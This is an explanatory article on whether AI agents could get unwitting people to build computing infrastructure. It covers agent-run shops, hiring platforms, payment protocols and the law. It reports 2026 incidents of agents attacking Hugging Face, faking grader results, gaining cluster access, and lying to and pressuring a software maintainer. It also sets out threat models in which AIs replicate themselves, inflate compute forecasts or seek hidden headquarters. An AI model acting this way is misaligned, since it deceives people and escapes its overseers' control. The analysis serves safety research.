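# People unknowingly building computing infrastructure for an AI

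## AI agents, computing power and people who do not know whom they serve

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions toward a goal, such as buying things, writing to people or running software, with little human direction. By 2026 some of these agents were hiring people. Luna, an agent that ran a shop in San Francisco, had commissioned a muralist by that April to paint its logo on the back wall, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*. Saporiti reports in *Andon Market, the shop run by an artificial intelligence* that Luna did not at first tell its suppliers that it was an AI. If Luna did the same with the muralist, the muralist took the job without knowing that the client was an AI.

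It matters little if people painting a mural do not know whom they are working for, but it would matter more if they were constructing a building full of AI chips. People could then do ordinary paid work, such as wiring a hall or signing for a delivery, as part of an AI's plan that no human had knowingly agreed to. As of December 2026, no case of an AI secretly building a data centre is publicly known, but it is unclear how anyone could tell if it happened.

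Agents differ from chatbots mainly in that they can take the next step without waiting for a person. For years, according to *Agency and Agents* (Mollick, 2026), AI sat in a chat window until somebody asked it for something. An agent runs in a loop. A language model reads the current situation and chooses an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which chooses again. An agent's abilities depend on the tools its owner has connected. Luna had a bank card, email, a phone line, internet access and the shop's security cameras. It had no hands, so it hired people who could stock shelves and unlock the door.

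Compute is short for computing power, the capacity to train and run AI models. It requires very large numbers of specialised chips, electricity to power them and equipment to cool them. One high-end AI chip draws about a kilowatt, roughly as much as a small room heater, and nearly all of that power becomes heat. Putting tens of thousands of chips in one place requires a purpose-built hall, heavy cooling equipment and a grid connection large enough for a town. The largest sites draw as much as a gigawatt, about the output of a big nuclear reactor. An AI agent with an account and a means of payment could rent chips that are already installed, but new capacity requires people to pour concrete and pull cable.

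A principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent, employee or contractor acts, and AI agents normally have one. RentAHuman is a website where agents can hire people for small jobs. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) notes that the hiring agent usually works for a company or a developer who connected it to the site. Luna's principal is Andon Labs, a startup that tests how AI agents cope with running real businesses. In its answers to Sherwood News, Luna named Andon Labs as the owner of the shop and of whatever came of it. So the muralist worked for Luna, which acted for Andon Labs.

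An unwitting worker does a task without knowing who ultimately directs it or what it is for. Couriers, for example, seldom know what is in the packages they deliver, and much other normal work is partly unwitting in the same harmless way.

### Three things a worker may not know

A worker may not know that an AI gives the instructions, who the principal is, or what the whole project is for. A worker can know any two of these things without knowing the third.

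Luna ordered the catering for Andon Market's opening. A caterer in that position can know that the customer is a shop on Union Street with a company behind it, and what the food is for, without knowing that software wrote the emails.

Semafor mentions an AI agent that was helping to run a convention, noticed that the beer was running low and paid a person to bring more. Even if the job listing had openly come from an AI and the purpose had been clear, the courier might never have learned whether the agent belonged to the organisers, a sponsor or an events firm that neither had mentioned.

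People can also be unaware of the purpose of their work. A shop assistant at Andon Market can know that the manager, Luna, is an AI and that Andon Labs pays the wages, and still mistake the store for an ordinary business. Luna was instructed to turn a profit, but PYMNTS reports that Andon Labs does not regard the store as a commercial venture. Its aim is to record what agents do with real money and authority, and The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* adds that the lab never expected a profit. If an assistant had asked Luna what the shop was for, the answer could therefore have been wrong even if it was sincere, insofar as an AI can be sincere.

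Sometimes workers are told almost nothing beyond what to do. Pérez Colomé (2026), in *Hire a human*, describes a RentAHuman listing that offered €9 to anyone who would walk slowly in circles in front of Porto City Hall for ten minutes and film it. The listing gave no reason for the task, but someone did it.

A rule requiring AI agents to disclose that they are AIs would achieve little here. Andon Labs treated Luna's failure to tell job applicants it was an AI as a fault that called for guardrails, and that seems right. If Luna had always disclosed this, the applicants and the painter would have known that an AI was writing to them, but not why. An electrician on a data-centre site might know that an AI draws up the work schedule, and know the name of the company on the gate, without knowing whether anyone at that company decided to build the data centre.

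### Four situations that look the same to a contractor

A contractor may get an email asking for a quote, send one, do the work and get paid. Luna's dealings with the tradespeople who fitted out the shop went roughly like that. Saporiti calls this part of the job simple, a matter of writing an email and paying the invoice. At least four different things could be behind such an email.

An agent may be carrying out a plan that its owner approved, as at Andon Market. According to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), the founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, put $100,000 in a bank account and gave the agent, Luna, a debit card. Luna then found the contractors and painters, while Andon Labs remained the formal employer of the staff. Whatever the painters knew, the owners knew what they had started, and only the owners' knowledge bears on whether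 the plan was authorised.

Or the agent may have gone beyond its instructions. Mollick recounts two examples from security tests of agents that lacked the usual safeguards. In July 2026 OpenAI had a large number of agents working on a set of hacking problems, some of them impossible, in environments that were meant to be sealed. The agents concluded that a grader was inspecting their methods. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a public site that hosts AI models, to try to find out more. Other runs gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

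In the other example, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Anthropic's model Mythos 5 a hacking challenge and access to the internet. The agent submitted malicious code to an unrelated software project, then invented several people to pressure the project's human maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer is probably the closest match so far to an unwitting worker whose help an agent sought for something its principal had not approved. Neither episode was strictly an attempt to obtain computing power. The break-in at the research cluster came closer, but according to Mollick, the agents were trying to get a good score on the test.

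There may instead be a person behind the agent who wants to stay hidden. Pérez Colomé describes a similar but harmless case, in which someone earned $70 for standing in a Budapest square for two hours with a sign announcing that an AI had hired them. An artist, Peter Weiler, had posted the offer on RentAHuman to try out the site. Someone with something to hide could use the same arrangement, and the site's labels would not expose them. Iman YeckehZaare, a researcher at MIT, examined 779 listings and counted 676 labeled "human" and 72 labeled as an agent or bot. Users or the platform set those labels, and YeckehZaare found nothing in the public data that would let an outsider verify them.

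Finally, the agent may be gathering compute for itself, to pursue a goal that nobody gave it. Why an AI might do this needs a separate argument. This is the most worrying of the four possibilities and the only one without a known real-world example.

The email and the payment can look identical to the contractor every time. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, a law article on customer-service chatbots, notes that consumers have no way to judge, when they rely on a bot's promise, whether the business authorised it. A builder who deals with an agent by email is not in a much better position.

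An unauthorised compute plan is an AI's effort to gain computing power without the approval of a responsible human who knows what it is for. The definition includes an agent that gathers compute for its own ends and one that exceeds its instructions to obtain compute. It excludes an agent that carries out its owner's informed decision, even if the builders know nothing about the purpose. It also excludes cases where a person hides behind an agent, because that person knows what the compute is for. This is ordinary concealment, which may be a crime, but the AI is incidental to it.

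The definition does not depend on the agent's motive. An agent that rents ten times as many servers as its owner agreed to meets the definition whether the extra machines help with the assigned task or serve a goal of its own. This makes investigation easier, because approvals are usually recorded, while an AI's ultimate goal may be very hard to establish.

Broad instructions make it harder to tell which purchases of computing power an owner has authorized. Andon Market's post *On Running a Real Business*, published in Luna's name, describes dozens of decisions a day, most of them made without human input, with the difficult ones going to "the Board". For an agent with that much latitude, an instruction to "turn a profit" would presumably cover a small cloud subscription for stock records, but not the lease of a hall of chips on the theory that a smarter agent would sell more. Reasonable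 owners would disagree about purchases between these extremes, so the only safe course is for the agent to ask first.

### When a human approves without understanding

The case is harder when a responsible person signed the proper paperwork, but everything that person knew about why the compute was needed came from the AI.

Andon Labs staff still approve Luna's significant purchases for Andon Market, according to Moneywise's *‘It feels dystopian’*. Suppose Luna requested a large server contract and included a page explaining how better sales forecasts would cover the cost. If a staff member found the explanation sensible and signed, it would be unclear whether a human had approved the plan.

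There is a decent case that an approval still counts as authorisation when the person giving it relied on someone else's account. A director who approves a new factory does not redo the engineers' calculations. If that invalidated the approval, hardly anything a large company does would count as authorised.

But the director hears from engineers, accountants and suppliers, who each have their own view of the factory, and a false story would have to fool all of them. The person signing for Luna's servers has only one source, which also drew up the plan. That person would have signed the page whether or not forecasting was the real reason, so the signature is not evidence about the reason.

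This can go wrong even if the agent is not scheming. Luna told an NBC reporter why it stocked a particular brand of tea, although the shop sells no tea. Moneywise reports that Luna admitted the mistake by email within minutes, writing, "I struggle with fabricating plausible-sounding details under conversational pressure". On another occasion, Luna claimed to have signed the lease, which its founders had signed. An approver who relies on explanations like these can approve something for a purpose that never existed.

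The shop's first dismissal was a small decision, but the people who approved it, by contrast, knew what they were approving. The Next Web reports that the worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts and that Luna had written an attendance policy months before, then lost track of it. People at Andon Labs told Luna to look up the policy and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended parting ways, and they reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. They could check it against the written policy and the worker's record of lateness, both of which existed before Luna made the recommendation.

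For compute, "approved with knowledge" has to require more than a signature but less than a full technical understanding of the project. A workable reading is that the approver must control the money and have the power to say no. Before committing, that person must know roughly how much compute the plan would acquire, who would control it and what would run on it. They also need at least one reason from a source other than the agent to believe the stated purpose. A customer's order or an engineer's own measurement of how busy the existing machines are would be enough.

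On this reading, a plan with a false stated purpose is unauthorised even if the approver was careful, because a deceived person did not know what they were agreeing to. A plan whose stated purpose was true but unchecked is probably better called "unverified", since the human did agree to what happened. The approver cannot tell the two kinds of plan apart until someone compares the stated purpose with what the machines are running.

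## Why an AI might seek more computing power, and why it would need people

An AI agent might buy more computing power than its owner allowed simply because extra machines would help with the job it already has. The argument that an AI would have people build a data centre for it takes more steps. Computing power is useful for almost any goal, and a capable agent may notice this. Past a certain point, getting more of it requires new chips and new buildings, and the agent would need people because robots mostly cannot do that physical work yet. There are objections to every step, and the weakest is probably the one from wanting computing power to wanting buildings.

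### Compute as a means to something else

The usual starting point is *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), in which the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different goals would tend to acquire resources, protect themselves and improve their own abilities, because each of these helps with almost any other goal. Omohundro used "drive" to mean a tendency that appears unless designers counteract it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and called it instrumental convergence. An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues to achieve another goal, as people buy train tickets to get somewhere. An agent that forecasts floods and an agent that designs shoes have different final goals, but both could test more options with ten times as many chips.

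More computing power can be useful to an AI without being worth the trouble of getting. Acquiring it takes time and money, and an agent that takes it without permission risks being shut down. An agent booking a flight gains nothing from a thousand more chips. The argument that an AI would seek more compute works best for goals with no natural end, such as earning or learning as much as possible. *GPT-2030 and Catastrophic Drives*, a set of fictional scenarios, includes one with a goal like that. A user leaves a model gathering information for several weeks, and the habit grows stronger than the model's safety training. The model then works out that it could gather information faster with more machines. The scenario is coherent, though fiction can't establish much more than that.

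AIs may also not want resources the way people do. *The Selfish Machine*, a paper on natural selection and advanced AI, discusses why a superior intelligence would want to dominate anyone. A natural answer for aliens is that they may well have evolved by natural selection. A language model does not have that history, so it may lack the desire. Even without that desire, Omohundro's argument applies if the agent looks far enough ahead to see what would help and nothing in its training holds it back.

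METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, has reported on whether AIs could start running unapproved copies of themselves inside the companies that make them. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* gives a simpler reason why they might. Developers reward models in training for solving problems by any available means, or at least for convincing people that they have. METR found that agents routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tests. An agent like that could take more compute for the same reason it cheats, which is to pass the test. This explanation requires no long-term ambition, and it fits the incidents of 2026 better than a general drive for resources does. It also predicts that agents would try to take less compute, because a data centre that opens two years later is no use to an agent that only wants to pass a test.

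### What agents have done so far

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) tried to work out why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. They spent six days at OpenAI with access to more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents did and thought.

OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. Those with impossible problems looked for a way to pass anyway, and wrongly believed that the grader was inspecting their methods. Wijk and colleagues judged that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked, and less to steal answers. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. Of the 533 that had been on the message board for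 at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% soon joined in, partly out of a general inclination to help their peers.

The agents did take some compute along the way, by running code on a machine rented by a hacked customer of Modal, a cloud company. They used the machine to reach the internet more easily, as a step towards getting a passing mark. This is roughly the kind of instrumental reasoning Omohundro described, on a very small scale.

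The agents also delegated work. One sent out hundreds of assignments, and others passed parts of their work further down. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had at some point received work that originated with that one coordinator. A construction project would need similar layers of delegation, but an electrician would have nothing comparable to the shared message board, which even the agents at the bottom of this hierarchy could read.

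OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). So an agent's principal can know as little about what it is doing as any contractor. An agent's logs may also be misleading about what it bought and why. In roughly 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated, agents had successfully faked some of what they appeared to be doing, though all the cases they found were small and the agents' stated aim was always to fool the automatic grader, never a human. The investigation covered events only up to July 13, before some of the break-ins at OpenAI itself, and there was so much text that the investigators left much of the reading to AI agents they described as often unreliable.

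The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident later the same month, which directly involved a person. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

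The worst incident was the agent's attempt to get malicious code past a software maintainer. The agent had researched the project's maintainers beforehand, and after someone publicly challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* identifies the challenger as a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, whom the agent then tried to discredit from a second account. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

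The agent was trying to finish the exercise. It sought approval, which only a human could give, and lied to get it. A belief that the whole thing was a simulation does not seem to fully explain this. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports simulated reruns of the situation in which Mythos 5 did often reason that it was in a simulation, but on invalid grounds. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

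However, the agents were running without the usual safeguards, and AISI found that in some runs a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules. Moreover, software maintainers expect strangers to send bad code and look for it, whereas cable installers don't usually check whether their client is real.

These events seem to be rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts, mostly from testing and training, for cases like four the company already knew of, in which its models had gained access to other organisations' systems. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts flagged by a first pass and found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. An earlier, narrower search had missed one of the four. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent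 root-cause investigations* reports that METR's list, which uses a wider definition, has 44 documented incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results. None of the incidents described here involved an AI building physical infrastructure or having people build it.

### Could an agent get compute if it tried?

AISI's RepliBench (2025) tested the separate skills an AI would need to copy itself, rather than whether it would choose to. The skills were obtaining money and compute, copying out its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), starting the copy on another machine and keeping it running. On 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, the best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a more than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Models could already rent cloud machines, but they struggled with identity checks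 and with keeping a copy running for long.

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the end of 2025 found that success rates on AISI's self-replication tests had risen from about 5% for 2023 models to about 60%. The tests are simplified versions of the real tasks, so 60% is not the chance that a model would escape. But the models of late 2026 are much stronger than the ones tested. The tests also go no further than rented machines, so they provide no evidence on whether an agent could manage a builder.

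In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), METR considered AIs that had escaped human control, earned money, bought compute with it and hid from the authorities. It estimated that they would take in hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they captured 5% of the market in business email fraud. It also estimated that gaming chips, which anyone can buy in a shop, made up about 10% of the computing power then available for running AI models. METR did not expect basic customer checks to stop such AIs, and it found no decisive barrier to their numbers growing large.

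Events since 2024 have made parts of that view more plausible and other parts less so. The agents METR imagined had to work for days and coordinate with one another, and the Hugging Face attack showed that agents can do both. Luna handles real money, though its owners are watching. The estimate for gaming chips is probably less accurate now, because companies have since installed enormous numbers of data-centre chips and the strongest models may be too big for gaming cards. If a model's weights take up five terabytes, one copy would need at least 63 H100s, a common data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. That would fill eight standard servers. On gaming cards with 24 gigabytes each, the same copy would need more than 200.

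Researchers disagree about where an agent of this kind would be easiest to stop. Some think fraud is very hard to stamp out but paying for compute is comparatively easy to block, since the agent must deal with a seller who can refuse. They add that an agent doing more business is easier to notice. Others answer that blocking such payments would mean controlling every sale and rental of an eight-chip server across many countries and sellers, some of whom ask their customers very few questions. They think even a concerted effort might leave some rogue agents running.

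The two sides disagree partly because they have different amounts of computing power in mind. Those who doubt that anyone could cut off the supply completely do not generally expect rogue agents to get a large share of the world's chips. Eight servers with eight chips each draw about 64 kilowatts, at a kilowatt per chip, which is less than a ten-thousandth of what the largest sites use. A purchase that size could pass unnoticed. An order for a hundred thousand chips goes to one of a few suppliers and usually involves a lender and a utility, all of which have their own reasons to find out who is paying. So the claim that an agent can easily be stopped at the point of payment is most convincing for purchases large enough to require a new building.

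### Why the agent would need people

Holden Karnofsky's 2022 essay on the blog Cold Takes, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, goes furthest in connecting compute with property and human helpers. Karnofsky sets motive aside and asks what AIs could do if they wanted to overpower humanity. He estimates that the computing power used to train the first human-level AI could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. The copies could earn money to buy or rent more hardware.

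Karnofsky accepts that people could make things harder for the AIs by switching off their servers. He suggests that the AIs would look for an "AI headquarters", a property where their servers were safe from shutdown, which human allies could rent or buy for them. Because the property would officially belong to humans, the authorities could find it very hard to detect what was going on. Most of the helpers in the essay know whom they are helping, whether the AIs won them over with promises or with threats. Karnofsky also briefly mentions people who unknowingly make robots that contain a hidden way for AIs to take control. He presents all of these as speculative examples and does not think the danger depends on any one of them.

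The need for human labor is the easiest part of the argument to accept at present. Somebody has to lay foundations, install switchgear, connect cooling pipes and replace failed parts. Robots on building sites generally do one repetitive job each, such as drilling holes or tying steel bars, and people do most of the rest. This could change during a long project. Even with much better robots, an AI would need somebody to make them, and a person or company legally able to own land and sign for a grid connection.

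It is less clear that the agent would want those people to be unwitting. Someone who knows the truth can agree to keep it quiet but can also report it, while an unwitting worker has nothing to report. But every extra worker might notice an odd instruction or a client who never turns up in person. The balance probably depends on the job. The agent would hardly have to lie to electricians or couriers, but it would have to lie to the few people who lend the money, sign the contracts and approve the purpose, who have the most reason to check.

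### Stealing or renting instead of building

Even if an agent does want far more compute, building a data centre would seem a foolish way to get it. A large one takes a year or more to build and involves permits, suppliers and neighbours. Breaking into existing servers can be much faster. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running their own code on its servers on the same day that hundreds of them turned to the attack. In the fictional scenario about the information-hungry model, the model never considers building. It breaks into smaller data centres and networks of hijacked computers because the largest sites are too well defended.

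Some prominent people in the field expect the same, though their warnings are about agents taking over machines that already exist. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the AI company Safe Superintelligence and formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, warned in 2026 about neoclouds, companies that mainly rent out AI chips and are smaller than the largest cloud providers. MindStudio's *Ilya Sutskever Warns Rogue AI Agents Could Hijack Neocloud GPUs* paraphrases him as saying that neoclouds have limited cybersecurity, and that the next agents to go rogue successfully will try to take one over to run more copies of themselves. He urged neoclouds to strengthen their defences and companies with good security models to help them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned that rogue agents could take over the internet, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026).

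These claims are predictions, and there is little evidence that an AI would target companies that provide AI computing in particular. *Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues, 2026) lists recent breaches at two such companies, Lightning AI and Fireworks. It does not attribute either breach to an AI agent, but it makes it more plausible that companies of this sort are vulnerable. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) reports that AIs have broken out of the environments meant to hold them and into other people's systems, but that full escape and the infiltration of an organisation from inside remain hypothetical.

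The owner of stolen compute can take it back, which is a serious drawback for the thief. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on July 13, two days after the main attack began. AISI stopped all of its runs within an hour of its security alert, although the agents had been misbehaving for up to three days by then. A building with a lawful owner and paid bills would last much longer, but so would a lawful rental, which wouldn't require the wait. Building only makes sense for an agent that wants more than it could quietly steal or rent, can wait for years, and can deal with everyone a large project involves. For an agent acting from outside, with no legitimate company behind it, this objection to building seems to me close to decisive.

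### An AI that a company already trusts

Building makes more sense for an AI that already works for a company putting up data centres. Such a company might use agents to forecast how much compute it will need, draft its orders and keep its contractors on schedule. An agent could overstate the forecast, so that the company built more than it needed, and later use some of the spare machines for work that nobody had asked for. It would not have to steal anything or invent a customer, and the land, permits and bank account would all be genuine. Karnofsky describes something close to the later use of the spare machines, in which AIs appear to be hard at work for a company while using its servers as their headquarters.

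A check on the customer would find nothing wrong, because the customer is who it appears to be. The weak point is the approver, as with Luna's imaginary server contract. An engineer who took their own measurements could expose an inflated forecast before the company ordered anything.

There are reasons to doubt this version too. An agent with that much access could misuse the machines already running, which would be quicker than waiting for new ones. It would also have to stick to its plan for years, but Luna lost track of its own attendance policy within months. Companies replace their models often, so the agent that inflated the forecast would probably be gone before the building opened, and its successor might not share its purpose or know about it. The agent could leave notes about the plan for its successor, but people could read them too.

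## How AI agents pay, sign and hold accounts

Meta released an AI agent called Muse in the United States and Canada on September 8, 2026. Within about six weeks, more than 10 million people had set one up (Osmonbekov, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, 2026). The most common use was shopping, and the average purchase was over $200. In the first week, Meta had to get Stripe, which processes Muse's payments, to raise its credit limits.

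OpenAI's rival agents, called Dots, can also buy things through any accounts the user connects. They used to require a $100 monthly plan, but on December 2 OpenAI opened them to people paying $20 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). Companies on ChatGPT Enterprise get them by default, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*.

Meta says that a Muse user must approve each purchase separately, even with a saved payment method, according to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026). Some newer payment systems let the user set limits in advance and the agent buy within them without further approval. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) reports that Visa and OpenAI think their joint system could eventually let coding agents buy compute. An executive at the Monad Foundation, a cryptocurrency organisation, says in a Linux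 Foundation announcement (2026) that agents already buy compute for the people and businesses they serve. These organisations have payment systems to promote, but if their claims are even roughly right, sellers of computing power will have no reason to find an AI customer unusual.

### One purchase from start to finish

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a public set of rules for the messages that agents, shops and payment companies exchange. It relies on payment mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a person has authorised an agent to buy, and within what limits. Software signs them with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that nobody has altered the text since. AP2 splits the mandate into two linked parts, one covering the goods, which goes to the shop, and one covering the money, which goes to the payment companies.

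AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes sample records for a pair of limited-edition gold trainers, women's size 9, at $199. Suppose a woman wants the trainers, which are not yet on sale, and asks her agent to buy them while she is at work.

The agent first drafts the limits of the purchase: one pair of this model, from this shop, for no more than $200, within the next hour. A separate screen shows the buyer these limits, and she confirms them, for example with a fingerprint. The software behind the screen then signs the mandate that contains them. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires that software to be ordinary code with no language model in it, so the agent cannot show her one thing and have her sign another. Whoever runs the screen can tell who she is. The mandate identifies the agent only by a public key, which stops any other agent from using the mandate.

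The agent then fills a basket, and the shop sends back a signed offer listing the goods and the price. So far the shop has dealt only with software, and it may not know whose software it is.

Next, the agent signs the final order with its own key and passes the payment half to the company that holds her card details, such as a digital wallet. According to AP2's *Flow Examples*, this company verifies the mandate and issues a payment token for the order. It knows the cardholder, the shop and the amount. It gets a hash of the basket instead of a list of goods. The hash is a short code computed from the basket's contents, and it would change if they did.

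The agent sends the token and the goods half of the mandate to the shop. The shop compares the order with the limits she signed, and its payment processor checks that the token belongs to this order before taking the money. The shop now has proof that a customer approved. It will need an address to post the trainers to, but it may learn little else about her. In one sample from the documentation, the only card details the shop receives are the last four digits, the card network and a reference number.

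Finally, the shop and the processor issue signed receipts. Nobody in this chain has learned what the trainers are for, but if she later disputes the purchase, the two halves and the receipts together show what she approved and what the agent ordered.

The agent's maker may also remain unknown. Under AP2, either an outside body, such as a card issuer, or the agent's maker vouches for the user's signature. If the maker does, the shop learns who the maker is. Otherwise AP2 leaves the identification of agents to the shopping system around it.

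AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably stop an attacker from slipping instructions to a language model, so they treat every agent as a potential attacker. An order for two pairs, or for one pair at $250, should fail regardless of why the agent placed it.

The AP2 specification describes passing a mandate from one shopping agent to another as possible in principle but does not cover how to do it. If a purchasing agent passed work down through several layers of agents, as agents did in the attack on Hugging Face, AP2 would not yet provide a standard way to trace the final order back to the person who signed the mandate.

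Most agents do not use AP2 to pay today. Lumar's *AP2* described the protocol's adoption as "early pilot" in July 2026. Google has donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that sets standards for signing in without passwords. Shikiar, who heads the alliance, says members from Visa and Mastercard chair the group that is turning it into a payment standard.

### What sellers learn under the other designs

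OpenAI and Stripe launched the Agentic Commerce Protocol together with Instant Checkout, a feature for buying things inside ChatGPT. Fortune (2026) reports that Instant Checkout was prone to errors and that few sellers adopted it. OpenAI retired the feature in March, but the protocol survived, and Eco dates its latest stable version to April 17, 2026. A buyer saves a payment method in ChatGPT, and for each purchase OpenAI sends the seller's payment processor an authorisation. The Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegated Payment Spec* limits each authorisation to a single use within set allowances. The processor returns a token, which OpenAI forwards to the seller. Any AI agent can use a checkout built this way, but the protocol lets a seller refuse particular agents or transactions. The seller relies mostly on the platform's assurance that a customer agreed to the purchase.

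Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol is mainly meant to help shops tell legitimate agents from malicious bots on their websites. According to VentureBeat, Visa vets agents and each approved agent gets its own signing key. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* describes how the agent signs its requests to the shop and the shop checks the signature. According to Help Net Security's *Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol sets new standard for secure agentic transactions*, the agent also sends its "intent", whether the shop already knows the customer, and optionally payment data. "Intent" here means only that the agent is there to look at a product or buy it, and doesn't include the reason for buying.

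Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google, and it can work with or without AP2. Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, calls it the evidence layer. Verifiable Intent ties the user to a cryptographic key, often one kept on their phone, and records the limits they set. The bank, the card network and the shop can each check the record but see only the part they need.

The x402 protocol, which began at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, differs the most from an ordinary card payment. It mostly uses stablecoins, digital tokens designed to keep the value of a currency such as the dollar. In the process BlockEden.xyz (2026) describes, a program requests something from a server, the server replies with a price, and the program repeats the request with a signed payment attached. The buyer needs no account with the seller. The same steps work for a browser, an app or an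 AI agent, so the seller can't tell from the payment alone which of them is buying.

| Design | Does the seller learn that the buyer is an agent? | Whose agent? | What limits apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | Yes | A user with a valid signature, who may be little more than a card to the seller. The maker in one version only | The seller sees those that bear on its order |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | Yes | The platform, plus whatever customer details the order needs | The token works once, within its allowances |
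| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | Yes, if Visa has approved it | The approved agent, and whether the customer is already known | Not part of the signed message. The user's spending caps can apply elsewhere in Visa's system |
| Mastercard's Verifiable Intent | Yes, where the record covers an agent | A user tied to a key | The seller sees the part disclosed to it |
| x402 alone | No | A wallet address | Only those the buyer's side has set |

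The designs overlap. AP2's documentation includes a sample purchase paid for through x402, in which the seller would receive a signed mandate along with the stablecoins. Visa, Mastercard, Google and Stripe are among the 40 members of the foundation that has run x402 since July 2026.

An agent that paid only with x402 would reveal the least about itself, but so far the payments are tiny. *x402 Open Payments. Open Governance* (2026), a set of slides from OSS Korea, reports about 75 million transactions in 30 days, worth $24 million in all. The average of 32 cents suggests that programs are paying for data and small computing jobs. A large data centre costs billions of dollars, so even a month of all x402 payments would cover only a small fraction of one. Stablecoins can move in larger amounts, but a builder or chip supplier who received millions from an unknown wallet would have good reason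 to ask about it.

### Who is bound when software makes a deal

American law accepted contracts made by software long before language models existed. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, or UETA, is a model law that every state except New York has adopted. Section 14 provides that electronic agents can form a contract with each other "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. It also covers contracts between a program and a human. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 similarly prevents a contract from being denied legal effect solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, provided that the agent's action is legally attributable to the person whom the contract would bind.

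So if the agent buys the trainers, the woman owes the money. UETA's official comments treat a program as the tool of whoever uses it, though the drafters foresaw that AI might one day act autonomously and left courts room to adapt. The word "agent" is confusing here because in its older legal sense it means a person who acts for another. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a standard summary of American case law, excludes computer programs from that definition. Legally, Luna is therefore closer to a tool that Andon Market uses than to its manager.

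These rules are less decisive when an agent exceeds its instructions. The seller will say the software belonged to the owner, who will say they never agreed to the order. A mandate helps settle the dispute because it records the agent's limits in a form the seller could have checked. Without one, a court has to work out what the owner allowed the software to do and what the seller could reasonably have believed.

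An agent that acts for nobody is riskier for the seller. E-SIGN's rule applies only if the law can attribute the agent's actions to a person, and a cloud company that rents servers to an ownerless program may have nobody to sue for an unpaid bill. The seller can demand payment first for a few cents' worth of data, but it will want to know who is legally responsible before leasing out a hall of chips for a year.

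### Why there is usually a company in between

An AI can control money without owning it. Software that has a stablecoin wallet's secret key can spend what is in the wallet. But ownership is a claim that a court will enforce, and American courts enforce such claims only for people and for organisations that the law treats as persons. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a dispute over a picture that an AI had made, a federal appeals court held that a machine cannot be an author under copyright law, partly because the statute assumes that an author can own property, which a machine cannot do.

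Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against treating AI as a legal person. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also bar AI systems from owning property and serving as company directors. No American state appears to have passed a law recognizing AI as a legal person. The European Parliament suggested a form of "electronic personhood" for advanced robots in 2017, but it never became law.

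A company is a legal person, so it can own land, borrow, hold a bank account and sign for a grid connection. An AI can do much of the work of running one. A company with a human signatory is therefore the obvious way for an AI to handle property, whether or not its plans are authorised. Andon Labs' founders signed the shop's lease for this reason. Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, requires a corporation's directors to be human.

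The law professor Shawn Bayern argued in 2014 that some American statutes on limited liability companies could let a company continue to exist with no members and with software in effective control. Critics replied that courts would not read the statutes that way, and under the model act that many states follow, such a company generally dissolves after 90 days without a member. Wyoming lets software manage certain companies but allows the state to dissolve one that is no longer under the control of at least one human. No court seems to have upheld a memberless company run by an AI.

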